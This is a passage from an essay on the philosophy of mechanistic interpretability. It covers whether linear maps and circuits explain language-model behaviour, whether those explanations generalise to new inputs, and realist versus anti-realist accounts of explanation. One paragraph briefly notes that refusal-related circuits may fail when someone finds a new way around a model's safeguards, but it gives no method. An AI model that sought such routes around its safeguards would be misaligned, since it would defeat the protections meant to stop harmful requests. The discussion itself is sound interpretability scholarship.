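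But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and they may not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear way. It also says that nobody has yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This only modestly supports using linear maps for language models, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

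Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map in exchange for a better match. Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, and never settled it.

Another option is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the maps worked on test examples that weren't used for training. But when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on an entirely different set, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a step that the model applies to any name.

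### Beyond the tested inputs

Circuits face the same problem, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates with a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing certain activations makes the model refuse more often, that effect may still disappear when someone finds a new way around the model's safeguards. Even if we know that a change would have made the model refuse one request it obeyed, we don't know what the same change would do on other requests.

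More tests don't help if they all have the same gap. In the paper's example, the sentiment of a text always changes along with its topic, so a method that relies on such data can't separate the two, however much data it has.

Suppose, similarly, that every sentence in a test names the recipient first, as in "Anna and Tom went to the bakery, and Tom gave the bread to". A circuit that carries the first name to the output fixes the right answer every time. If we then try sentences that begin "Tom and Anna" and the circuit alone gives the wrong answer, there are several possible reasons:

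- The model always copies the first name, so it makes the same mistake. The circuit explains its answers to both kinds of sentence, and the only error was to describe the circuit as identifying the recipient.
- The model uses another mechanism when the recipient comes second. The circuit still explains the original answers, but not the general ability to identify recipients.
- The model looks for the name that occurs only once in every sentence, and the circuit seemed sufficient only because of the reference values. It then didn't explain even the original answers.

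A circuit can therefore fail on new inputs and still explain the network's behaviour on the original ones. Striking a dry match explains why it lit, even though a wet match wouldn't have lit. But the failure refutes any claim that the circuit explains a general ability, and it gives us a reason to check whether the circuit played the same role in the original runs.

A good explanation should extend to new inputs and also be much simpler than the network. The complete list of weights determines the network's output on every input, but it isn't a good explanation because it is no simpler than the network.

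### Does explanation depend partly on us?

Several of these requirements depend on facts about people. An explanation should be simple given what we know, precise enough for our purposes and possible for us to understand. Some philosophers infer from this that there is no fully objective fact about which explanations are correct.

Franklin-Hall notes that a standard of explanation can depend on us through its content, as in "a correct explanation produces a feeling of insight", or through what makes it the right standard. She describes three routes to anti-realism.

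Bas van Fraassen defends a form of relativism on which the correct answer to a "why" question depends on what the conversation makes relevant. When a linguist asks why a model answered "Anna", the relevant facts may concern the text it learned from, while for an engineer they may concern attention heads. Traditional philosophers reply that conversations affect which explanation we choose to give, but not which explanations are correct.

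The second is functionalism, Franklin-Hall's name for the view that our standards are right because they serve our ends. Peter Lipton suggested that we explain effects by their causes, and not the reverse, partly because we can use causes to control effects. Functionalism fits circuit research well because many researchers want to control models. Its opponents, including Hempel and Strevens, value explanation for its own sake as well as for its practical uses.

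The third route, which Franklin-Hall favours, starts from the fact that philosophers discover the standards by studying the explanations scientists accept. But scientific practice depends on our history and abilities, so if the right standards are independent of us, it would be lucky if our practice matched them. She suggests that if people could learn about mechanisms more easily, they might accept only explanations that gave an event's full causal history.

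The full record of a network's computation is close to such an explanation. A being that could take in billions of multiplications at once might find the record satisfying and Strevens's shortened version incomplete. No experiment on the network could settle which standard of explanation was right, because both accounts contain only true statements. A realist might answer that we learn good standards from experience, as we learn other facts, or that the success of science is evidence that our standards are right. Franklin-Hall's example is a problem for the first answer, because experience doesn't seem to favour either standard.

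This argument does not refute Kim's form of realism, because that form requires only that a correct explanation describe a real determination relation. Franklin-Hall herself allows that someone could be a realist about the explanatory relation while accepting that the form of an explanation depends on us. On this view, we choose the question, the level of detail and the terms, and the network then determines whether an answer is true.

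The untrained Pythia models show why a realist keeps determination as a requirement. The algorithm that checks the order of the names is the wrong explanation of what those models do, even though it is short, easy to understand, and might be exactly what someone wanted to know. It would still be wrong if our interests changed. Our interests have more influence over the full record, because it is already true and we can make it a better explanation by leaving out what doesn't matter to the question.
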